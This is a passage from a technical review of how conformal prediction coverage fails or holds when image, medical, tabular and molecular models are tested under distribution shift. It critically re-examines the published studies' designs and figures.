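The improvement may come partly from the design of the experiment. Fillioux and colleagues write that they adapted the models to ImageNet, but also that they tested them on the version of ImageNet "used for adaptation". It is therefore unclear whether the probe also learned from part of each shifted collection, which would remove much of the shift. A second experiment in the same paper makes this a serious possibility. In that experiment, CLIP received few or no ImageNet examples per class before being tested on the shifted collections, and its threshold-score sets for the sketches held between 14.7 and 16.5 labels. Coverage of individual classes was on average 10 points away from the 90% target, so overall coverage can't have been much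 below 80%. In the main experiment, CLIP covers 87.7% of sketches with 3.2 labels per set. A better probe doesn't explain the difference, because on ordinary ImageNet images the main experiment's sets are no smaller than the second's. Until somebody repeats the test with probes trained only on ImageNet, the figures in the table are best read as an optimistic bound on how these models perform with a frozen threshold.

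### Newer re-collections and photographs from the field

Later papers mostly measure how badly a frozen threshold fails so they can use it as the baseline for a correction. *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (Kasa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that coverage with a frozen threshold is consistently below the target across many shifted data sets and networks, then introduces a correction based on the entropy of the network's predictions.

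*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports results for ten classifiers trained only on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, with a coverage target of 80%. The classifiers were tested on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, newer test sets with 2,000 images each and equal numbers per class. With thresholds set on CIFAR-10 data, coverage was 66.2% on CIFAR-10.1 and 63.9% on CIFAR-10.2. The average set held 0.89 labels, so at least 11% of images got no label. With thresholds set on 1,000 labelled images from the new test set instead, coverage returned to 80.1% and 79.4%, with 1.35 and 1.48 labels per set.

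These gaps of 14 and 16 points are larger than the nine points on ImageNet-V2, even though the task has ten classes instead of a thousand. The lower nominal coverage may be part of the reason, because it sets a stricter threshold, and more of the true-label scores lie close to a threshold in the middle of the distribution than to one in its thin tail. The 2026 measurement, made with newer correction methods, confirms the older finding that faithful re-collection is enough to break the coverage guarantee.

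iWildCam is closer to a deployed system than benchmarks built from web photographs. Its images come from camera traps, which animals trigger as they walk past, and the task is to name the species. Each camera has its own background, light and local animals, so a new location changes both the images and the mix of species. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) includes iWildCam as a benchmark with real-world distribution shifts.

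*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) found that, with a 90% target and no correction, the shift in iWildCam lowered coverage by roughly ten points. This is about the same as the drop for the six networks on ImageNet-V2, and much smaller than the drops on drawings or on images selected to be difficult.

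## Medical models moved to other hospitals, scanners and cohorts

Medical researchers call their version of the frozen-threshold test *external validation*. They run a finished model on patients from an institution or study that supplied none of the model's training data.

When a medical model moves to another hospital, the images, patients and labels can all change at once. Scanners from different manufacturers give the same tissue different colours and contrast, and laboratories cut and stain it differently. A cancer centre sees more advanced disease than a screening programme, and the *prevalence*, the share of patients who have the disease, also differs. Labels change because doctors disagree about borderline cases and studies may define the disease differently. Medical cohorts are often small, so a gap in coverage may partly be noise.

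### Prostate biopsies on two scanners

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect of changing the scanner in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*. Their networks detect and grade cancer in digitised prostate biopsies from a Stockholm screening trial. When the test biopsies came from the same laboratory and scanners as the training data, coverage was close to the nominal 99.9%. The conformal predictor's sets missed the true label (benign or cancer) for 1 of 794 biopsies, while the network alone made 14 errors. The sets contained both labels for 22% of the biopsies, which would go to a pathologist.

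The scanner experiment used 449 slides that the trial had digitised on both an Aperio and a Hamamatsu machine. The network was trained only on Aperio images, 2,152 in total. On the Aperio versions of the 449 slides, the error rate matched the tolerated rate to within chance. On the Hamamatsu versions, it exceeded the tolerated rate at every nominal level. The patients, staining and diagnoses were identical, so the change of scanner must have caused the gap.

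The guarantee also failed on 330 slides from the Karolinska University Hospital and 1,220 from the Stavanger University Hospital, both of which used a different laboratory and scanner. The pathologist who had graded the training biopsies also graded the Karolinska slides, so a change of grader can't explain the failure there. At Stavanger, local pathologists made the diagnoses. The case mix also differed, with benign biopsies making up 56% of the calibration set, 33% of the Karolinska slides and 71% of the Stavanger slides.

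Olsson and colleagues plot these error rates as curves and check them with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest distance between two cumulative distributions. Coverage is a cumulative distribution of true-label scores, so this distance is also the largest coverage gap at any nominal level. They needed 49 slides to detect the change of scanner, 10 to detect the difference at Karolinska and 12 at Stavanger. If they used the same test with the usual 5% cut-off, a sample of 49 would reach significance only if the largest gap was at least about 20 points, and samples of 10 or 12 only if it was at least about 40 points. These are rough estimates of the largest gap at any level, and the gap at a 95% target could be much smaller.

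They also tested 179 biopsies with rare tissue types, such as unusual cancers and benign growths that look like cancer. The network alone misdiagnosed 44 of them. The conformal predictor made three errors, but it flagged 80% of the biopsies as unreliable. Its larger sets passed the unfamiliar cases to a person, as a user would want.

### Lymph nodes and mammograms

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, used Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node slides from five clinics. They cut 50 slides with marked tumour regions into small patches and trained five ResNet-34 networks to tell tumour from normal tissue on patches from three of the clinics. They calibrated APS on 1,000 patches. Coverage matched the target on other patches from the same three clinics but not on patches from the remaining two.

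The results appear only as curves, and the size of the gap is not stated. The curves start at 97.6%, the networks' accuracy, so they show only very high targets. This difficulty is common in two-class problems, because a model that is right 97.6% of the time already exceeds a 90% target by giving one label per patch. Its coverage could come down to 90% only if some sets were empty.

In a separate test, Mehrtens and colleagues resampled patches from the original clinics to change the proportions of tumour and normal tissue. Coverage again missed its target. The scanners, staining and annotators stayed the same, so the change in prevalence was enough to break the guarantee.

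Recomputing the threshold on 1,000 patches from the two new clinics brought coverage back to the target. However, those clinics contributed only about 20 of the 50 slides, so the calibration and test patches probably came from the same slides. Coverage could be lower on new slides from those clinics.

They also point out that, with two classes, a coverage figure means little without the set sizes. A model can reach 90% coverage by giving 80% of patients one correct label, 10% both labels and 10% one wrong label. It can also reach 90% by giving 90% of patients both labels and 10% one wrong label, which would be useless to a doctor.

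Lu, Chang and colleagues (2022) found a similar problem with mammograms in *Three Applications of Conformal Prediction for Rating Breast Density in Mammography*. They trained networks to rate breast density on the four-grade scale radiologists use, from entirely fatty to extremely dense. The source data came from DMIST, a screening trial with 108,230 mammograms from 33 sites, of which they kept 10% for calibration and 30% for testing. They then tested the networks on 8,603 mammograms from Massachusetts General Hospital. With the threshold score and coverage targets of 85%, 90% and 95%, coverage fell much further below target at the hospital than on DMIST, and the prediction sets were larger. This held across a variety of network architectures, though Lu and colleagues give the coverage only as a plot.

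The sets were already hard to use on DMIST. At the 95% target, coverage across all of one network's predictions was about 95%, but discarding the sets that contained all four grades removed 56% of the predictions and left the rest with 88% coverage. Calibrating on 33 sites did not preserve coverage at the hospital, where the network returned all four grades even more often for the two densest categories. A set with all four grades always contains the correct one, so every miss was in a smaller set, and only the smaller sets gave the radiologist any information.

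### Four patient cohorts

Moving a model between cohorts can also cause problems when its inputs are laboratory values or gene measurements rather than images. Four studies set a threshold on one cohort and applied it to another.

- Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, predicted chronic kidney disease, calibrating on records from India and testing on records from Boston.
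- Yasar, Yagin and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, sorted pancreatic tumours into two molecular subtypes, classical and basal-like, which respond differently to chemotherapy. They calibrated on CPTAC, a cancer research cohort, and tested on another, TCGA.
- Papangelou, Kyriakidis and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction*, sorted lymphomas into three subtypes by gene expression.
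- Bondade (2026), in *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment*, predicted which patients with mild memory problems would develop Alzheimer's disease within four years.

The last column of the table counts patients whose prediction set was empty or contained more than one label. Ranges cover several classifiers or conformal procedures.

| Study | Target patients | Nominal coverage | Coverage on target | Patients without a single label |
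|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eniolade, kidney disease | 97 | 90% | 20.6% to 24.7% | 0% to 53% |
| Yasar and colleagues, pancreatic cancer | 150 | 95% | 78.0% to 85.3% | 0% to 5% |
| Papangelou and colleagues, lymphoma | 789 | 95% | 96.7% | 38% |
| Bondade, Alzheimer's disease | 411 | 90% | 96.9% | 38% |

The results range from a total collapse to coverage above the target. The details of each study explain much of the difference.

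### Why the kidney models collapsed

Eniolade trained five classifiers on records from a hospital in Vellore, India, with 24 measurements per patient. Of the 400 patients in the data set, 60 were used for calibration and 61 for testing. All five classifiers ranked the test patients perfectly, and coverage on them was between 80% and 98%. The experiment also used Boston patients from a small public extract of the MIMIC-IV database, released for software development and workshops. Eniolade describes the experiment as a stress test and warns against reading it as an estimate of clinical performance.

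Noise from the small cohorts can't explain the result. With 60 calibration patients and 97 test patients, coverage on exchangeable data would vary by about five points around 90%, but the observed coverage was more than 65 points below the target.

The most obvious difference, prevalence (62.5% in the Indian data and 23.7% in Boston), can't explain the drop in coverage. The random forest's prediction sets contained the true label for 59 of the 61 Indian test patients. Even if both misses were among the 23 healthy people, the worst case for a move to a healthier population, coverage of healthy people would be 91%. Reweighting to the Boston mix would then give about 93% overall, but measured coverage there was 20.6%.

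The simplest explanation for logistic regression's low coverage is that it labelled every Boston patient as diseased. It gave each patient exactly one label, and its coverage was 23.7%, the same as the share of patients with kidney disease (23 of 97). The other classifiers' coverage differed from this by at most three patients, and all five ranked the Boston patients about as well as chance.

The inputs could plausibly have become meaningless. Seven of the 24 measurements were missing from the Boston data, so Eniolade filled them with typical values from the Indian records. The other laboratory values were averages over a hospital admission. The definition of the disease also changed, from the diagnosis recorded in the Indian data to a cut-off on estimated kidney function. The collapse shows the risk of combining incompatible records, but it is weak evidence of how much coverage a working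 model loses when it moves to another hospital.

### Pancreatic cancer and 21 calibration patients

Yasar and colleagues compared four procedures, all with a 95% coverage target. Split conformal prediction with a separate threshold for each subtype covered 84.7% of the TCGA patients, as did a version that weights calibration patients by how closely they resemble the new cohort. CV+, which reuses the calibration data through cross-validation, covered 78.0%. Conformal risk control, used here with a single threshold for both subtypes, covered 85.3%.

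Yasar and colleagues attribute the shortfall of about ten points to the difference between the cohorts. However, the calibration set had only 21 patients, nine in the smaller subtype and twelve in the larger. At a 95% target, a finite threshold needs at least 19 calibration cases, so the thresholds for both subtypes should have been infinite. They used the ordinary 95% quantile of the scores instead, which can't exceed the largest score. Leaving ties aside, a threshold at the largest of nine scores gives 90% coverage on average, and the largest of twelve gives 92%. Even without a shift, the expected coverage would be about 91%, with a standard deviation of about six points. The observed 84.7% is only about one standard deviation lower.

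The result for conformal risk control is stronger evidence of a shift, because its single threshold is set using all 21 patients. On exchangeable data, the result would be 85.3% or lower only about 4% of the time. The cohorts probably differ in a way that affects coverage, but the ten-point figure is a poor estimate of the size of that effect.

The small calibration set also limits what the comparison can show about weighting. When the unweighted threshold is already at or near the largest calibration score, a weighted quantile of the same scores can hardly go any higher. Weighting made no difference at the 95% and 90% targets, and at 80% it lowered coverage from 84.7% to 82.0%. There may also have been little for the weights to correct. A classifier trained to tell the two cohorts apart from the genes that define the subtypes did only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.58. (AUROC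 is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.)

The labels are another possible cause. Yasar and colleagues assigned each tumour's subtype by comparing its gene activity with the average of its own cohort, so the same tumour could get a different label in a different cohort. A second established labelling method agreed with theirs for 79% of tumours in CPTAC and 71% in TCGA, and most disagreements concerned borderline tumours. Weights based on gene activity can't correct for this kind of change in labelling.

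With a larger calibration set of 70 CPTAC patients, coverage was 93.3%, 82.0% and 76.7% at targets of 95%, 90% and 80%. The 82.0% figure is about two standard deviations below its target, and the other two are within one. Yasar and colleagues take the persistent shortfall as proof that the shift is the main cause, but these results don't support so strong a conclusion.

Recomputing the thresholds on labelled TCGA patients raised coverage to 98.4%, 97.3% and 89.3% at the 95%, 90% and 80% targets. However, 61%, 50% and 6.5% of patients, respectively, did not get exactly one label. It is unclear how many patients the recalibration used, because the paper gives the size of the local calibration set as 37 but the number from its smaller subtype as 42.

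### Two cohorts where coverage held

Papangelou and colleagues trained and calibrated on a data set of 1,311 lymphoma samples and tested on 789 from another. A statistical test detected a difference in distribution between the two (p = 0.017). Coverage was 95.2% on held-out patients from the first data set and 96.7% on the second.

The shift was real but didn't make the task harder. The classifier without conformal prediction misclassified 16.3% of patients in the first collection and 16.4% in the second. Both collections used the same gene-expression array and the same way of preserving tissue, which avoided the technical differences that usually accompany a change of laboratory. The prediction sets were also often large, with two or three labels for more than a third of patients in each collection.

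In the first lymphoma collection, Papangelou and colleagues excluded from the coverage calculation 278 patients who did not belong to any of the three subtypes. When they ran the predictor on these patients, it gave 30% of them a single subtype. Such patients would turn up in a real clinic, and no set of subtypes could contain their true label.

Bondade's study set its thresholds using calibration scores from 330 patients who joined the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative in 2004 and 2005, then applied them unchanged to 411 different patients who joined in later phases, between 2010 and 2021. The share who developed Alzheimer's disease fell from 50.6% in the first group to 17.8% in the second, but coverage in the second group was 96.9%, above the 90% target.

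Bondade set a separate threshold for each outcome, which protects coverage against a change in prevalence as long as patients within each outcome stay similar. The later patients also seem to have been slightly easier to classify, with an AUROC of 0.879 compared with 0.866 in cross-validation on the full study. The *calibration slope*, which measures how strongly actual risk rises with predicted risk, was 2.06 in the later group. A slope above one means the predictions were too cautious, which fits the excess coverage, although Bondade calls this overconfidence. The study kept similar clinical protocols throughout, so this was a milder change than a move to an unrelated clinic.

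Coverage at the ten largest sites in the later phases ranged from 77% to 100%. The lowest figure comes from a site where the prediction sets missed three of 13 patients. A site that size with true coverage of 90% would have three or more misses about 13% of the time, so this is no evidence of a problem there.

### Moving a model without collecting new labels

Most of these studies have a single target institution or cohort. Tuwani and Beam (*Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, 2023) instead moved models between many hospitals in the eICU database, which holds intensive-care records from 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. They chose hospitals with enough patients for each of three tasks: predicting death from data on the first 48 hours in intensive care, eight types of diagnosis from the whole stay, and the remaining days in intensive care from the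 first 24 hours.

At each source hospital, they trained a regression model or a random forest on 70% of the patients and calibrated on the other 30%. They then measured coverage at another hospital and repeated this for 100 random splits. They compared ordinary conformal prediction with a weighted version that gives more weight to calibration patients who resemble the target hospital's patients. Computing the weights requires records from the target hospital but no outcomes.

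| Task | Hospitals | Evaluations below 90%, ordinary | Evaluations below 90%, weighted | Average set size, ordinary | Average set size, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 16 | 63% | 5% | 1.31 labels | 1.64 labels |
| Eight diagnoses | 7 | 78% | 27% | 4.85 | 6.81 |
| Remaining days | 15 | 60% | 10% | 7.9 days | 34.0 days |

Weighting greatly reduced the number of failures but made the prediction sets much larger. Death has only two possible labels, so an average set size of 1.64 means that at least 64% of patients got both. The average interval for remaining length of stay was 34 days wide, which is too wide to be useful for planning beds when a typical stay in the database lasts two or three days.

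Even if the hospitals were identical, measured coverage would often fall slightly below 90% by chance, perhaps in four evaluations out of ten, because conformal prediction aims just above 90% and the evaluations used several hundred target patients. The ordinary method's failure rates of 60% and 63% are therefore less severe than they look, although the worst shortfalls were around 30 points. The weighted method's failure rates of 5% and 10% are well below that chance rate, which suggests that its sets were larger than a 90% target required.

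The two hospitals' patients differed enough that a classifier could tell which hospital a patient came from with an average AUROC of 0.94. Tuwani and Beam conclude from the success of the weighting that this covariate shift is the main difference between the hospitals. But larger prediction sets raise coverage whatever the cause of a gap, so weighting that enlarges them this much could succeed even if the assumption of covariate shift were wrong. Tuwani and Beam suggest that other kinds of shift may explain the weaker results on diagnoses.

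### Finding the cause of a gap

An external validation can identify the cause of a coverage gap only if the researchers hold other factors fixed, as Olsson and colleagues did by scanning each slide twice. To isolate the effect of labelling habits, researchers could have the source hospital's pathologists label a sample of the target cases.

Researchers can use existing results to check whether a change in prevalence explains a change in coverage. They reweight the source's coverage of each class to the target's class proportions. If the result matches the coverage measured at the target, the change in prevalence is enough to explain the difference. If it doesn't, as with the kidney data, something within the classes has changed as well.

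Recalibration is much less informative about why coverage fell, because it restores coverage after any kind of shift. The recovery on Camelyon17 and TCGA shows that the old threshold was wrong for the new patients, but not whether scanners, prevalence or labels were responsible.

Testing whether the inputs have changed does not replace measuring coverage. Coverage held on the lymphoma data sets although they differed significantly, but it was below target on the pancreatic cohorts, which looked almost alike on the genes that define the subtypes.

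The coverage gap at one outside hospital is also a poor predictor of the gap at another. In Tuwani and Beam's experiments on predicting death and length of stay, when ordinary conformal prediction fell short of 90% coverage, the shortfall ranged from one to thirty percentage points, depending on the pair of hospitals.

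## Tabular and molecular data after a change in time, place or chemistry

Business records allow a cleaner comparison than hospital data because one table can supply many prediction tasks that go through the same shift. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) used the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural experiment of this kind.

### Eight tasks and one pandemic

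The records come from SALT, a supply-chain data set. Each task is to predict one field of a sales order or of an item in an order, such as the payment terms or the supplying plant. Lee trained LightGBM classifiers, which sum the outputs of many small decision trees, on records from before February 2020. Lee then used the first half of the records from February to July 2020 to set an APS threshold with a 90% coverage target, the second half to check it, and records from after July 2020 as the test set. Each threshold is based on at least 35,737 records, so calibration noise is negligible.

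For each task, Lee trained 50 models that differed only in their random seed. An earlier preprint, *Conformal Prediction Under Distribution Shift*, differs from the published paper in several results, including the main correlation and the effect of adaptive updating.

The table gives average coverage in per cent and drops in percentage points. The placebo is a pre-pandemic version of the experiment, and the last column shows how much a model depends on its most important input. Both are explained below. Incoterms are standard trade terms that set who pays for a shipment and who bears the risk.

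| Field to predict | Classes | Coverage, check | Coverage, after July | Drop | Drop, placebo | Concentration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8 | 13.7 | 77.1 | 0.0 | 54.2 |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5 | 21.8 | 71.6 | 0.5 | 50.7 |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6 | 12.4 | 71.2 | 2.0 | 47.3 |
| Shipping point (item) | 69 | 91.2 | 72.7 | 18.5 | 1.5 | 48.8 |
| Incoterms (item) | 13 | 95.0 | 83.7 | 11.3 | 0.6 | 28.9 |
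| Plant (item) | 35 | 92.0 | 81.4 | 10.6 | 1.8 | 23.9 |
| Incoterms (order) | 13 | 95.5 | 87.0 | 8.5 | 1.2 | 23.7 |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 42.6 |

The drop is the difference between the two coverage columns, whereas the coverage gap is measured from the target. Coverage of Incoterms for whole orders fell 8.5 points but ended only three points below the target.

Coverage collapsed on three of the eight tasks but barely fell on sales office, although the calendar shift was the same for all eight. Coverage also varied widely between seeds, so someone who deploys a single model can't infer its coverage from the average. For sales group, the median model covered only 0.5% of cases. For shipping point, the median was 89.9%, close to the target, but a minority of failures pulled the average down to 72.7%.

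Coverage on sales group was already six points below the target at the early-2020 check. Lee attributes this to the large number of classes and the use of APS without randomisation, but the conformal guarantee holds for any number of classes, provided the threshold and the sets use the same score. It seems more likely that the shift had already begun, since the check came later than the calibration data.

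For the placebo, Lee trained on 2018, calibrated and checked on the first half of 2019, and tested on the second half. No task lost more than two percentage points of coverage. For every task except sales office, the drop during the pandemic was 6 to 143 times as large. The comparison isn't exact because the placebo models had a different training window, but ordinary change over six months clearly reduced coverage far less than the pandemic did.

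### Dependence on one input

Lee attributes the collapses to models that depend heavily on one input whose values rarely recur, such as a sales document number. Only 2% of the document numbers in the training and test records occur in both.

To measure this dependence, Lee uses SHAP values, which split each prediction into contributions from the individual inputs. Let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be the average absolute contributions, with φ₁ the largest. The *SHAP concentration* is

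C = φ₁ / (φ₁ + φ₂ + …).

At C = 50%, one input contributes as much as all the others together. Developers can calculate C before deployment because it needs only the validation records. The rank correlation between C and the coverage drop is 0.83 over the eight tasks and 0.85 over 16, after adding eight outside data sets. The sales office task is the clearest exception, with C = 42.6% and no drop in coverage. Lee attributes this to another input, the sales organisation, because 61% of its values occur in both periods.

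A short derivation supports the idea. If the true label has probability p, each label ranked below it has probability at most p. With K labels, these lower-ranked labels total at most (K−1)p, so the true label's APS score is at least 1 − (K−1)p. If the dominant input contributes nothing to the true label's probability after the shift and the other inputs contribute a uniform guess, then p = (1−C)/K, and this bound rises with C. For shipping condition, the bound is 0.52, while the average score observed in one run was 0.98.

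The placebo results don't fit this account well. Coverage barely moved in late 2019, although document numbers would have been just as new then as in 2020. The numbers were also new in the records from February to July 2020, where coverage on shipping condition was 93.5%. New values at calibration time should not lower coverage by themselves, because the calibration scores already reflect them. Something must also have changed between the calibration and test periods.

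The evidence on the inputs is also inconsistent. Lee lists the shift in each of six inputs for the order-level tasks, and the document number is not among them. Lee also reports a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 1.0 for the sales organisation, meaning no overlap between training and test, which contradicts the 61% overlap that supposedly protected sales office.

### Wrong or merely too confident

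The failing models' accuracy rose on all three collapsed tasks, by 11.9 points on shipping condition, 4.0 on payment terms and 1.0 on sales group, although Lee describes the models as confidently wrong. They did become more confident, since the entropy of their predictions fell on all three tasks.

The way APS scores labels may explain this. A label ranked first with probability 0.98 has an APS score of 0.98. If the model was less confident during calibration, the threshold may be lower than that. The prediction set is then empty, and a correct, very confident prediction counts as a miss. Implementations often avoid this by always keeping the top label or by adding randomisation, but Lee did neither.

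On shipping condition, the average true-label score rose from 0.54 in calibration to 0.98 in the test. A score that high can mean that the model ranked the true label near the bottom or that it ranked it first with near certainty. Accuracy also rose, which suggests that the second case was common. The sales office results show that this can happen, since the average score there was 1.00 in both periods and coverage was 99.9%.

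If this explanation is right, part of the collapse comes from the score rather than the shift. Rerunning the models with the threshold score would show whether it is, because that score gives confident correct labels the lowest values. Until then, the drops of more than 70 points are best read as results for non-randomised APS, not for conformal prediction in general.

### Why shift detectors did not help

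Lee also ran three standard tests for a change in the inputs. The maximum mean discrepancy measures the distance between two samples. A classifier two-sample test trains a classifier to tell old records from new ones. The population stability index, common in credit scoring, compares histograms. All three detected a shift on all eight tasks, but their correlation with the coverage drop was at most 0.19.

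The design makes a low correlation almost inevitable. Five tasks share the same order-level inputs and three share the same item-level inputs, so a test that uses only the inputs has two data sets to work with rather than eight. It gives the same result for payment terms and sales office, although payment terms lost 77 points of coverage and sales office lost 0.1. The item-level inputs shifted more than the order-level ones, but the three largest drops in coverage were all at order level. A shift also counts as detected when the stability index is above only 0.002, far below the 0.1 at which credit analysts usually start to pay attention.

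The model's entropy would have been a misleading warning sign, because it fell on the three tasks where coverage collapsed and rose on those with milder drops. The same mismatch appeared in the ImageNet transformers whose prediction sets shrank on drawings while their coverage fell.

### Other models and other data

The concentration measure works best for the model on which Lee developed it. The table compares five kinds of model on the same eight tasks, with averages calculated from the published drops. XGBoost and CatBoost are also boosted trees, while a random forest averages the predictions of independently trained trees.

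| Model | Average drop (points) | Largest drop (points) | Correlation of concentration with drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 33.6 | 77.1, payment terms | 0.83 |
| XGBoost | 27.4 | 80.4, shipping point | 0.55 |
| CatBoost | 9.8 | 61.8, shipping point | 0.67 |
| Random forest | 15.4 | 50.0, sales group | 0.30 |
| Neural network | 47.7 | 82.3, shipping point | 0.43 |

Only LightGBM's correlation is significant at the 5% level. On shipping condition, LightGBM lost 71.6 points of coverage and CatBoost lost 1.1, while on shipping point CatBoost did much worse than LightGBM. The neural network had a concentration of only about 28% on sales group and payment terms, but it lost 78 points on sales group and 61 on payment terms. CatBoost, XGBoost and the random forest each ran with a single seed, so their ranking is uncertain, but the loss depends on the model as well as the data.

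Lee proposes treating models with a concentration above 40% as vulnerable. The cut-off falls in the gap between 28.9% and 42.6% in the supply-chain results, so those eight tasks can't test it independently. When each task was left out in turn and the cut-off was chosen from the other seven, the left-out task was classified correctly in seven of eight cases, but all eight tasks come from one data set and one shift.

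The eight outside data sets are a better test, although four of them have no real shift and served as controls. Without the controls, the correlation across the remaining 12 tasks is still somewhere between 0.64 and 0.86, based on the published figures. Only two outside data sets lost more than 15 points, and the rule identified one of them. The table shows the four outside data sets with documented shifts, followed by results from a separate check.

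| Data and shift | Concentration (%) | Coverage drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Covertype, forest type in a new wilderness area | 49.8 | 81.8 |
| KDDCup99, a new mix of network attacks | 21.1 | 15.9 |
| PAMAP2, physical activity of unseen people | 19.2 | under 15 |
| Gas Sensor, later batches from drifting sensors | 7.3 | under 15 |
| Covertype, a different split by area | 12.5 | 8.0 |
| Adult, income of people aged 50 or over after training on younger people | 27.5 | 1.4 |
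| Amazon reviews, new users and dates | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| CivilComments, toxicity across demographic groups | 26.2 | −0.7 |

The KDDCup99 result ranged from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 73.5, depending on the seed. The Covertype collapse could instead be explained by a change in tree species. Lee associates the training areas with spruce, fir and lodgepole pine, the calibration area with ponderosa pine, and the test area with cottonwood and willow. If the species are as separate as that suggests, the training data contained few examples of the test species, and almost any classifier would fail whatever its concentration.

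Another data set, a three-class task from Stack Overflow, had a concentration of 48.9% but gained seven points of coverage. Lee excludes it, arguing that coverage has little room to fall with so few classes, yet Adult and CivilComments have only two classes and count as successes for the rule. Including the Stack Overflow task lowers the main correlation from 0.85 to 0.65. The concentration measure is an interesting lead for boosted trees, but the evidence for it comes from one author and includes few independent cases of failure.

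### What the repairs cost

One of the three remedies Lee tried was adaptive updating, which adjusts the threshold after each hit or miss. It raised coverage by 47.5 percentage points on shipping condition, 60.0 on payment terms and 71.8 on sales group. But the sets for shipping condition then held about 30% of the 45 classes, or 13 to 14 labels. The sets for sales group held 74% to 89% of 459 classes, or 340 labels or more, which is too many to help someone filling in an order. The preprint had reported that adaptive updating left coverage at 0%, so this result deserves an independent check.

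Over ten seeds, coverage dropped less with RAPS than with APS on sales group (10.4 points instead of 73.5) and payment terms (35.1 instead of 79.9). It dropped more with RAPS on shipping condition (67.8 instead of 60.4) and shipping point (20.5 instead of 9.3). On sales group, the RAPS prediction sets contained an average of 232 labels.

That set size fits the overconfidence explanation. The RAPS penalty was 0.01 for each rank after the fifth, so the 232nd label carries a penalty of 2.27, and the threshold must have been well above 1. A label ranked first can't score more than 1, so a correct top label was always included, however confident the model was. Shipping condition has only 45 classes, which limits the penalty to 0.4 and may be why RAPS did not restore coverage there.

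Retraining every three months raised coverage on the shipping condition task by 18.9 points, to about 41%, less than half the target. Coverage rose by 15.5 points on payment terms, which was not statistically significant, and from 0.0% to 2.2% on sales group. These tests used one seed. After correction for testing three tasks, the gain on shipping condition is not significant either (p = 0.11).

### Income across American states

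Census data make it simple to test a change of place, because the same questionnaire covers every state. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) includes an experiment that calibrates on people in New York and tests on people in South Dakota. The model predicts from nine characteristics whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the coverage target is 80%. Each of 100 runs drew 2,000 people from each state. Coverage fell below the target, but the paper shows the size of the gap only in a plot.

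Weighting the New York data to resemble South Dakota's population reduced the gap but did not close it. Earlier work had found that the two states differ both in their populations and in how people's characteristics relate to income, and weighting can correct only the first difference.

*Not all distributional shifts are equal* found the same pattern in a psychology experiment and its replication, where the outcome was a person's willingness to share COVID-19 headlines. With 811 participants from the original study as the source and 1,583 from the replication as the target, the coverage of both ordinary and weighted conformal prediction fell below 80%. Repeating the study with new participants was enough to lose coverage, as re-collecting ImageNet was.

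A move between states can also raise coverage. In *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022), intervals for census data with the threshold set in California covered more than the 90% target when tested in Pennsylvania, and were wider than necessary. This would happen if prediction errors were smaller in Pennsylvania, for instance because incomes vary less there.

Two other papers use census data by state, but neither tests a move to an unseen state. *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) splits the records at random within each of ten large states, and *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) has the same 31 states in its calibration and test data. TableShift, a 2023 benchmark of natural shifts in tabular data, would suit such tests, but there seem to be no published coverage figures for it. Lee cites it only as related work. There is thus much less evidence on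 tabular data than on images, and the few census results disagree even on whether coverage rises or falls.

### Molecules with unfamiliar cores

Chemists screening for new drugs often apply a model to molecules unlike those it was trained on. Researchers imitate this with a *scaffold split*, which groups molecules by scaffold and assigns each whole group to one part of the data. A molecule's scaffold is its core of rings and the chains that link them, without the side groups. A random split would put near-identical molecules in both the training and test data and make the model look better than it is.

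In *Reliability-aware molecular screening for drug-induced liver injury in predictive toxicology*, Jin, Sun and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a drug can damage the liver. They split 475 molecules in 20 different ways into training, validation, calibration and test sets with no scaffold in common. Their main model was a neural network that takes a molecule as input, represented as a graph of atoms and bonds.

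With ordinary split conformal prediction and a 90% target, coverage averaged 93.7% over the 20 splits, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The formula given earlier for the noise in a single run gives the same spread for exchangeable data, using 47 calibration molecules (the average here) and 54 test molecules (the middle of their range).

The calibration scaffolds were as new to the network as the test scaffolds, and both came from the same collection, which helps explain the result. A scaffold split of this design is therefore weak evidence about the coverage to expect on a new chemical library. Testing that would require calibration molecules that share scaffolds with the training set and test molecules that do not.

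Jin and colleagues tested transfer on two outside collections of drugs, DILIst and DILIrank 2.0. They removed every molecule whose structure or scaffold occurred in their own data, which left 140 and 216 molecules. Five of the networks then produced prediction sets, using the thresholds from their original calibration molecules. The first row of the table comes from a repeat run of the 20 splits. No set was empty, so the last column, the share of single-label sets that were correct, can be calculated from the other two.

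| Test molecules | Coverage | Sets with both labels | Single-label answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scaffolds, same collection | 93.4% | 52% | 86% |
| DILIst | 83.4% | 53% | 65% |
| DILIrank 2.0 | 75.7% | 43% | 57% |

The gap on DILIst is only about two standard errors, given the small samples, but the 14-point gap on DILIrank 2.0 is too large to be chance. The last column is more worrying than the coverage figures. On DILIrank 2.0, single-label sets were right 57% of the time, little better than chance. Most of the remaining coverage came from sets that contained both labels. The network's AUROC fell from 0.86 on its own collection to 0.60 on each of the two outside collections.

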